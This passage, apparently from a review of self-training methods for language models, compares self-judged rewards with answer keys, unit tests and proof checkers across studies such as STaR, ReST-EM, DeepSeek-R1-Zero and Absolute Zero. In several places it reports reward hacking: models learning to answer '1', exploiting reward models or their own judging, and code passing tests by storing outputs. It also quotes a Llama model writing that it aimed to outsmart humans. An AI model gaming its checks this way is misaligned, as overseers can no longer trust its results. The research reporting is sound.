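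*Questioning the Questions* (2026) traced R-Zero's eventual collapse partly to its questions. A problem that leaves out a necessary fact or contradicts itself has no correct label. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds, and filtering increased it further. This would happen if attempts at an impossible problem partly agree, so the filter keeps it, while attempts at a sound, easy problem agree almost completely, so the filter removes it. By the fifth round, the Challenger was also repeating the same problems in different words.

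To find out whether invalid questions harm the Solver, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507, about 40% of the set, were invalid in the first version. For the second, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them while keeping the subject and difficulty about the same. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline, but it doesn't show how much of the decline they explain. The repair also relied on a much stronger model from outside the loop.

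*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has a model write its own problems, but these are programming tasks, so a computer can check the answers by running the code. The labels then don't depend on how often the model agrees with itself.

### What delays a collapse

Researchers who favour self-generated rewards reply that collapse is avoidable. The methods they propose differ in how much they rely on input from outside the model.

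Early stopping uses a small set of problems with known answers to find the best point to end training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and this was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The method needs very little outside information, since the known answers are used only to decide when to stop. But it preserves the gain without extending it, because training still has to end after 600 steps. The sudden jump in reward might serve as a warning that requires no known answers, though the researchers knew what the jump meant only because they were also measuring accuracy.

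Another method keeps the judge fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every DAPO problem and stored the winning answers as labels. Always answering 1 then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1, so the shortcut no longer works. Training was much more stable than with a vote that changed during training, and worked about as well. The method needs no information from outside the model, but wrong labels are never corrected. Zuo and colleagues consider an updating vote essential, because a better model casts better votes.

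A fixed judge prevented reward hacking in this experiment but encouraged it in Intuitor's, probably because the two experiments fixed different things. This one fixed the answer, which can be matched in only one way, whereas Intuitor's fixed a scoring rule. Such a rule scores any text, so a model in training can keep searching for text that scores well.

Thresholds limit training to questions on which the model's judgment is more reliable. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's attempts agreed most often, a selection that doesn't require true answers. Training ran for three passes over these problems without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true answers. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that training a model on its own judgment must break down. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, didn't collapse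 on these easy problems either.

The easy problems protected against collapse because the average reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left the model little to gain from a shortcut but also little to learn. Shafayat and colleagues say a collapse could still occur with longer training. A threshold based on agreement also keeps any question to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

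Adding true answers to the reward explicitly restores the outside signal. When Zhao and colleagues weighted confidence and true answers equally, Qwen2.5-3B solved 63.2% of the 500 MATH problems, slightly fewer than with true answers alone. Using the two rewards in sequence worked better. One pass with confidence followed by one with true answers gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true answers. The difference is 14 problems, so the result needs replication, but it suggests that training on a self-made reward can usefully prepare a model for training on true answers.

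Methods that use only the model's own output cannot correct an answer the model consistently gets wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an outside tool to check the answers before a vote among them determines the reward, so a correct answer can win even when a wrong one is more common.

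## Self-training with an external check

A self-rewarding loop becomes a different method when an answer key, a test or a proof checker replaces the model as the judge of its answers. The model may still write everything it learns from, but the loop is no longer closed.

When a model learns from its own probabilities, sharpening can eliminate a right answer that is less common than a wrong one. Filtering the model's attempts with an answer key removes the wrong ones, so training on the rest makes the right answer more common, even if it started out less common than the wrong one. But a key can only select from what the model produces, so if no attempt is right, the model has no solution of its own to learn from.

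### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with large sets of questions that had answers but almost no worked solutions. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Their loop, which Kumar and colleagues later adapted to two-attempt conversations, has four steps:

1. The model reads about ten worked examples, then writes a solution to each training question.
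2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a solution that leads there. The program keeps those that end correctly and removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the new model starts the next round.

The hints address the weakness of relying on an answer key. Without them, the model stops improving once it stops solving new training problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved.

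| | Prompted with examples | Trained on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

STaR's final score on CommonsenseQA nearly matched the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times as large that was trained only on the answers. STaR also improved GPT-J's addition. GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums at first, 32% after one round with hints, and 89.5% of sums with up to five digits after 16 rounds.

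These gains levelled off too. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy stopped rising and reported the best result. On GSM8K, that took 36 rounds without hints and ten more with them. By then the model had usable solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems, and almost none of these came from the hints. Without hints, the model found solutions to a quarter of the training problems but solved only a tenth of the test problems, so it had probably learned some of the training problems individually. The loop could not get started with GPT-2, an older model, even on addition.

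### More attempts at each problem

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind ran a larger version of the loop, called ReST-EM, on PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They checked the solutions against an answer key or unit tests, then fine-tuned the original model on at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. They left out hints, which in early trials had produced many solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

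Extra attempts make a model more likely to solve harder problems. If it solves a problem on one attempt in 20 on average, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. STaR takes only the model's most likely solution each round, and that solution may be wrong every time.

The larger PaLM 2 model gained about six points on MATH, most of them in the first round. It solved 41% of test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop seems to have helped a little. But Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs, and in another test a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, so differences of a point may be due to chance. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores.

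Accuracy on the training problems rose in every round, even when accuracy on new problems did not. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted, learning the particular problems instead of a general skill. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, which would explain why the overfitting was worse on APPS. More training problems can restart the gains because an answer key stays accurate however long training lasts. In a self-rewarding loop, more problems cannot correct a judge that keeps approving the same mistake.

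Training also raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8%. Sharpening each question separately would have left the vote unchanged, so training must have changed which answer was most common on some questions. A single answer from the trained model was still less accurate, at 41.9%, than the untrained model's vote.

ReST-EM gave the model problems and marked its answers, but did not need human solutions. When the researchers trained on one solution to each of about 5,000 questions, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. They suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to the text it would normally produce. But the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

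### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong answers, while reinforcement learning trains the model to make them less likely. Reinforcement learning also samples from the latest version of the model at every step, instead of collecting one large batch per round. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold.

The company started from a base model with 671 billion weights and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. A program scored each attempt, giving equal weight to whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the required format for reasoning and answer, but it did not judge the reasoning itself.

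At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and solution length jumped. The old limit had therefore been holding the model back. The finished model solved 95.9% of 500 MATH problems and correctly answered 75.8% of a difficult set of GPQA science questions.

People wrote no solutions for this run, but they had written the questions, the answer keys and much of the base model's training text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models. It credits this exposure with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The result shows how much ability a reliable check can bring out in a model already trained on relevant text. Whether such training also adds new ability is disputed.

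The gains were also narrow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output often mixed languages and was hard to read, and the model won only 24.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. After further training that included human-edited examples and reward models, the final DeepSeek-R1 won 87.6%.

### What each check guarantees

External checks differ in how closely what they verify matches what people want. The table ranks five, from the closest match to the loosest.

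| Check | What it certifies | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Who won | Bad moves that the opponent failed to punish |
| Formal proof checker | That the proof establishes the formal statement | A statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Running a program | What the program returns for a given input | Pointless programs, and some whose results vary |
| Unit tests | Right results on the tested inputs | Programs that fail on other inputs |
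| Answer key | That the final answer matches | Lucky guesses and wrong reasoning |

In a game, the external check is the same as the goal, because the rules define winning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero used the same design for all three games and became stronger than the leading programs in each. Earlier attempts to write down rules for playing Go well had failed, so programs had to learn it from game records or self-play.

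AlphaZero relies heavily on its own evaluation of positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the chess program it played. It could win with so few only if it evaluated them well. It learned to do this from the results of millions of games, in which poor evaluations tended to lead to losses. Self-play also supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage. Neither advantage carries over to a task where no rule decides the outcome.

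Proof checkers come close to this in mathematics. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, combines a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check each step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry earned full marks on four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. Their score of 28 out of 42 was one point below the gold-medal threshold. Lean needs to check a proof only once, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 could check its own ordinary-language proofs repeatedly and still miss a flaw.

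Lean does not check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AlphaProof, which used 80 million statements translated automatically into formal language, according to Nature Asia (2025). According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, these came from about a million ordinary problems, and the translation had a pass@1 of 60%. A mistranslation probably does little harm in training, because a proof of a different statement can still be valid, but it matters when someone wants the original problem solved.

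Unit tests guarantee much less than a proof does, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. It can even pass by returning stored outputs instead of calculating them. More tests make both problems less likely but can't rule them out.

Checking a model's answer against an answer key doesn't verify its reasoning. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess gets the same reward as a reasoned answer. Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem when they sampled solutions at a higher temperature. More of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the model's intermediate steps gradually became nonsense and it stopped improving.

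*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) compared an answer key with a formal check of the reasoning on logic puzzles, where bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 13B with STaR. Keeping every solution with the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but the model still sometimes reasoned for a few steps and then guessed. Keeping only solutions whose reasoning a formal tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. Both versions used the same training loop, so this is direct evidence that a stricter check can make self-training more effective.

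Chen and colleagues also rank checks, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the checks rank higher. Their evidence is less direct because it compares different subjects. Mathematics and code have the best checks, but they also have plentiful practice problems and may be easier to learn by trial and error.

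### Problems from the model, answers from a computer

ReST-EM and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still needed people to collect problems. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes the problems as well, starting from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A Python interpreter, which runs the model's code, supplies the answers. There are three kinds of task:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
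- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs, their outputs and a short description, write the program.

The interpreter runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different results. This catches most unpredictable programs, but one that returns the result of a coin toss passes half the time. The writing task uses a weaker check than the other two, because the interpreter only tests the model's program on examples. The researchers hide half of those examples from the model so that it can't pass by memorising the outputs.

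The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. If it solves a problem on a fraction s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for having written it, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. For example, a problem solved on two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the model solves only rarely. In R-Zero, labels were less reliable for harder problems because the labels came from the model's own majority vote. Here, the difficulty of a problem doesn't affect the accuracy of its label.

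The best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on tests of code and mathematics, 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on problems collected by people. But the two started from different models, so the table compares models that started from the same one.

| Starting model | Before training | *Absolute Zero* | Best result with human-collected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
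| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Self-written problems did better in only one of the three comparisons, the one with a model already specialised in code. None of the three is a controlled test, because the rival models also differed in training method and amount of data. Strikingly, though, training on self-written code raised the Coder model's average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1.

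Larger models improved more, by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tasks like those it practised, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. Training the version based on Qwen2.5-7B to write better problems added only 1.4 points to its average, so most of its gain came from training it to solve them.

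An interpreter can only check what follows from a program, so it can't teach the model facts such as the score of a basketball game. It also doesn't check what the model writes before its answer. During this training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward covered only answers and formatting, so it did not discourage such text, and the researchers concluded that the method still needs oversight.

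### Where checks run out

Most subjects have no such check. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training data because it could not easily check whether they were correct. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable reward, it relied on examples annotated by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. The model improved little there.

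Good checks also take human work. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 competition programming problems whose original tests were not public, and had one of its models write programs to generate new tests. Some of these tests were invalid, so the company ran correct submissions against them and discarded the tests that those submissions failed. It then picked the tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. A model did most of the writing, but the method works only for problems that already have many correct and incorrect submissions from people.

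Models can also exploit gaps in a check. DeepSeek avoided reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs. A rule that compares two numbers has fewer loopholes, but a fixed check can still have some, as with the program that stores its test outputs.

### Rubrics and trained graders

Researchers are trying to extend checking to open-ended work. Chen and colleagues' survey covers 318 papers on evaluation, including work on rubrics and judges, and 82% of them appeared in 2026. Some methods replace one overall verdict with several narrower ones, as a rubric does by listing what a good answer must contain.

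Whether a rubric is external depends on who applies it as well as who wrote it. Suppose a rubric for a travel plan for a week in Lisbon requires the plan to stay within a budget and the museums to be open on the days of the visits. A program can add up the prices. But if the model checks the opening hours from memory and remembers them wrongly, it will approve a plan that contains the same mistake. Soft-SVeRL is therefore only partly external, since the model applies the list of requirements itself, but labelled examples connect its checking to some outside judgment.

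A trained grader is external to the extent that it was trained on outside judgments. DeepSeekMath-V2's first grader was trained on experts' scores, so it could apply their judgment to proofs they had never read. By the last rounds, the graders supplied the new labels and the loop had become largely internal, although it still relied on what the graders had learned from the experts.

DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness is harder to classify. To train it, DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and matched the preferred and rejected answers for length overall. These ratings are external by definition, since DeepSeek-R1 did not produce them. But both models were trained from the same base model, so they probably share some errors, and a reward model trained on DeepSeek-V3's ratings could pass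 these on to DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek used its reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The comparisons used for reward training came from DeepSeek-V3, which was given a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the training judgments were made in much the same way as the test's. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching this kind of judging, which makes it weaker evidence of better answers than a gain on a test with an answer key would be.

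## Closed loops compared with training on an answer key

Many results for self-judged and externally checked training come from different models, problems or amounts of data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the outside check. To measure that effect, researchers have to train the same model twice on the same problems and change only the judge. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Their loop is strictly closed, starting with only a model and a set of problems without answers, while an oracle marks the solutions in the comparison runs.

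### Knights and knaves

The researchers mainly used logic puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ada says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ada were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. His statement would then be true, making Ada a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ada is a knight and Ben is a knave. The number of people sets the difficulty, since two people allow four combinations and eight allow 256. A program can generate the puzzles and mark the answers, and an answer counts only if it identifies everyone correctly.

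Qi and colleagues trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In the basic method, the model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer counts as good if the model approves it at least 10 times and as bad if the model rejects it at least 10 times. The program discards the rest. A good and a bad answer to the same puzzle form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The researchers tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

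They compared four strategies:

- Single round: the model trains once on pairs made from its first attempts.
- Revision: the model criticises an answer in writing and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. A pair consists of an answer it judged wrong and the next version, which it judged right.
- Iteration: the trained model repeats the basic method on the same puzzles.
- Curriculum: the model trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

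### Smaller gains in each round

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights. The last column averages the seven puzzle sizes.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Two self-judged rounds | 74.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 43.3 |
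| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round with the answer key | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One self-judged round, then one with the key | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

The three self-judged rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The last gain is smaller than the standard deviations reported for the two scores being compared, 1.6 and 1.9 points, so it could easily be chance. Each self-judged score is also the best result from four thresholds. In the third round, the other three thresholds gave scores between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the best score from the second round. The average over the four thresholds was 39.6% after one round, 42.2% after two and 42.4% after three, which suggests the third round added almost nothing.

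Each new round also started from the version that had scored best in the previous round. If the researchers chose that version by its test score, the true answers slightly influenced an otherwise closed loop.

Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points between self-judged training and training on an answer key. That range compares several kinds of self-judged runs with an answer-key score of 53.3%, which the model reached after two stages of training. After one round of each kind of training, the gap is 5.9 points, and self-judged training achieves about 62% of the gain from the answer key.

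Harder training puzzles did not close the gap. The self-judged curriculum reached 44.8%, compared with 43.3% for two rounds on easy puzzles, a difference within the reported spread. Training on easy puzzles and then hard ones beat mixing them from the start by 3.7 points when the model judged itself and by 4.5 points when the oracle did. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) had more success by raising difficulty gradually, taking models from easy to hard arithmetic and mazes without labels for the hard problems. The paper suggests that harder problems of other kinds will need stronger verifiers.

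The curriculum experiments also show when an answer key is most useful. The table gives the final score for each combination of judges, using the best threshold for any self-judged stage.

| | Second stage self-judged | Second stage with the key |
|---|---|---|
| First stage self-judged | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| First stage with the key | 48.0 | 53.3 |

When the second stage used the answer key, it made no difference whether the first stage had too. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that training on confidence could prepare a model for training on true answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that future work try supervised training first, then self-judged training to sharpen the result, but their own scores on these puzzles were better when the key was used last.

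### Learning from unreliable verdicts

To test the judges, Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 right and 50 wrong answers to the easy puzzles. Gemma 3 4B approved 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. Gemma 3 1B approved 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

These rates give a rough estimate of how many preference pairs point the right way. Suppose a judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the odds that the judge preferred the right one are

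a(1 − b) : b(1 − a)

For the 4B model, a is 0.52 and b is 0.42, so about 60% of such pairs are correctly labelled. For the 1B model the figure is 52%, barely better than chance. This fits the results, since the best threshold raised the 1B model's score only from 7.8% to 8.4%, and the other three lowered it. Qi and colleagues emphasise that the small model rejected most right answers, which left it few good examples to learn from.

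After one round of training, the 4B model approved 31 of 50 right answers and 9 of 50 wrong ones, which would make about 88% of the pairs correct. But the next two rounds added much less than the first, so poor judging alone doesn't explain the levelling off, though the estimates are uncertain with so few answers.

The wording of the judging instruction also mattered. On a separate set of 60 puzzles, the 4B model judged with 53.3% accuracy when given an instruction written for knights and knaves, and 60.0% when given the best general instruction. For the 27B version, the figures were 68.3% and 90.0%. The puzzle experiments appear to have used the knights and knaves instruction, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap to the oracle.

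### Does the gap close with scale?

Revision gave the best single-round results for the larger models. The table compares it with the basic method and the oracle, each with one round of training.

| Model | Before | Basic method | Revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
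| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

With revision, Gemma 3 12B came within 0.8 points of the oracle, a gap smaller than the reported spread. Revision achieved 0% of the oracle's gain with the 1B model, 72% with the 4B and 87% with the 12B. Qi and colleagues conclude that closed loops become much more effective as a model gets better at checking and revising, but leave open whether the trend continues beyond 12 billion weights.

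On 100 easy puzzles, one revision by the 4B model fixed 27 of its 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of its 59 right ones, raising its total from 59 right answers to 74. By the break-even formula, revision at those rates helps if a model's initial accuracy is below about 76%. The 1B model fixed about as many answers as it spoiled.

There are several reasons to doubt that the gap will keep closing. The oracle helped the larger model less, adding 6.1 points to the 12B model's score compared with 15.6 to the 4B's. Gemma 3 12B already solved 77.7% of the easy puzzles before training, so marking its attempts at them could teach it little. On puzzles with six to eight people, it still failed more than 70% of the time after training with either judge. The oracle also marked only first attempts, not revisions, so the comparison is between a perfect judge and a weaker one that had better material.

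The basic method, which used the same material as the oracle, showed no such trend between the two larger models. It achieved 62% of the oracle's gain with the 4B model and 59% with the 12B. Qwen2.5 7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but achieved only 16% with either method, so model size is a poor predictor of this share across model families.

Other studies show no clear trend with size either. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated the same share from published results. For Zhao and colleagues' confidence reward on Qwen2.5 models, it was 95% at 1.5 billion weights, 76% at 3 billion, 111% at 7 billion and 107% at 14 billion. For Shafayat and colleagues' majority vote, it ranged from 55% to 100%, with the lowest figure from the largest model, Qwen3-14B-Base. But that model trained on DAPO, the hardest of their problem sets, so size may not be the cause.

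*The Self-Verification Cliff* finds that the gap between how well a model generates answers and how well it picks the best of them is larger in the stronger generator. Compared with the model's own choice, selection was 3.5 points better when a stronger model from another family did it and 2.3 points worse when a weaker one did. The study tested selection on difficult problems and did not train models on the selected answers, so it doesn't contradict the 12B result. But it suggests that a result on easy logic puzzles may not carry over to problems at the limit of what a model can solve.

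### Weaker gains on ordinary mathematics

Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes mathematics problems, proofs and science questions. The model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and by 2.9 points on word problems that involve tables, but fell by 0.2 points on GSM8K. Doubling the training data to 40,000 samples brought little benefit and lowered some scores.

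They attribute the weaker gains to the difficulty of judging open-ended solutions, where a flawed argument can look plausible, but acknowledge that they can't separate errors in judging from a mismatch between the training questions and the tests. There is some reason to doubt that judging errors explain the weaker gains, because on a sample of MATH problems the 4B model judged 81% to 89% of solutions correctly, depending on the instruction, which is far better than on the puzzles. The model also had less room to improve, since it solved three quarters of the MATH500 problems before training.

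OpenThoughts3 has no answer key for many of its questions, so the researchers did not run an oracle comparison on it. The small gains are evidence that closed loops do little for a model already good at ordinary mathematics, but they don't show how much more training on an answer key would have helped. The paper also lists scores for Intuitor and Absolute Zero, but the researchers caution that those methods started from different models.

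Repeated rounds raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it in 32.

| Gemma 3 4B | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| One round | 40.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| Two rounds | 43.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

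Qi and colleagues interpret this as sharpening, because the model more often gives answers it could already reach. The puzzle results support this less than they seem to. The puzzles have so few possible answers that 32 random guesses would include the right one about 60% of the time, so much of the 78% could be luck. MATH500 answers are harder to guess, but pass@32 had little room to rise there. The paper also doesn't report pass@32 for the models trained with the key, so it is unclear whether the oracle would have done better on this measure.

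*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports that self-judged training brings limited improvement on problems unlike those in training. After training only on puzzles with two or three people, the 4B model solved 19.7% of those with six to eight, up from 10.3%. In the paper, the researchers note that they tested a deliberately minimal loop, without tools, a second model or online reinforcement learning, so the results don't set a ceiling for every kind of self-training. In their conference slides, they make the less defensible claim that self-judged training doesn't improve performance on unfamiliar problems.

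### The same problems with a vote and with a key

Wilson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems in the same order. One run rewarded answers that matched an answer key, and the other rewarded answers that matched the majority vote among 16 attempts. After 20 steps of 256 problems each, they sampled 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems.

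Training on the majority vote raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points gained by training on the answer key. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on the vote and to 84.5% after training on the key, so the closed loop achieved only about a quarter of the key's gain on this measure. Training on the vote mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently, while training on the key more often changed which answer was in the majority.

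The vote did surprisingly well on single answers, given that the starting model's majority answer was right on only about a third of the training problems. Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that reinforcement learning combines the rewards from a whole batch of problems into one change to the weights. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answers to it. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can do harm if they all push the weights in the same direction.

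Random errors don't push in a common direction. Suppose a right answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0, and each mark is reversed with probability ε. The average reward is then

(1 − 2ε)r + ε

Training compares each answer with the average for its group, so the constant ε has no effect. If 20% of the marks are wrong at random, the expected change to the weights has the same direction as with a perfect key but is 60% as large.

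Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a measure that is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure stayed at about 1 after they reversed 20% of the key's marks at random. It fell to 0.29 when they instead reversed 20% by a rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. With about 30% reversed by the rule, training would have pushed the model slightly away from the right answers. Errors from the majority vote behaved like random ones. On all five models tested, the vote and the key gave changes in the same direction, within measurement error.

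This may explain how Gemma 3 4B could learn from pairs that were only about 60% correct. The more dangerous kind of judge has a consistent preference, such as for long answers. Its errors add up, so it can mislead training even when it agrees with the key most of the time.

The explanation is incomplete, because the run with the answer key still finished ahead. Doubling the number of problems per step didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues note that 256 problems were already enough for the true signal to outweigh random errors, so the gap must have another cause. They also found that the errors from successive steps were slightly aligned and so built up a little faster than chance would predict, but they don't claim this explains the gap. They trained only one model and ran each reward twice.

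In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's own written verdicts with training on its confidence and on an oracle. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, training on verdicts worked much better than training on confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, but recovered while the number of right answers kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

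He and colleagues call these verdicts an external reward, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The loop is still closed by the definition used here, since the model does the checking. The result is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that a closed loop can work well when the model is a competent judge of the task. However, it comes from a game in which checking takes one line of arithmetic, and in the same study, rewards based on confidence or agreement rose and then collapsed on large problem sets.

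The length of training affects the results of all these comparisons. Wilson and colleagues report results after 20 steps, and Qi and colleagues stopped after three rounds. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced the answer key with a majority vote or with confidence in longer runs, and all but one of its models eventually failed. The exception, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, remained stable on mathematics problems when a majority vote supplied the reward, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was confidence.

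## Which problems a self-trained model gains and loses

Qi and colleagues attributed their model's gains on logic puzzles to sharpening, because its score rose when it had one attempt per puzzle but hardly changed when it had 32. A model's average score can also rise through expansion, in which it begins to solve problems it never solved before.

Suppose a model solves each of 50 test problems one time in five and never solves another 50, so its average score is 10%. After training, it solves each of 45 of the first 50 four times in five and never solves the other 55. Its average rises to 36%, but it has lost five problems and gained none.

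Researchers therefore compare the two models problem by problem. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) give each model k attempts at every problem and list the problems it solves at least once. The expansion rate is the share of all problems that only the trained model solves, and the shrinkage rate is the share that only the untrained model solves. In the example, with enough attempts, expansion is 0% and shrinkage is 5%. Both rates depend on k, because a model gives almost any text some tiny probability and so could produce nearly any answer given enough attempts.

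### Base models catch up

The main dispute about whether training can expand a model's abilities concerns reinforcement learning that checks the model's answers against an answer key. The key avoids the errors a model makes when it rates its own answers, so if this training fails to expand the model's abilities, inaccurate grading is not the reason.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

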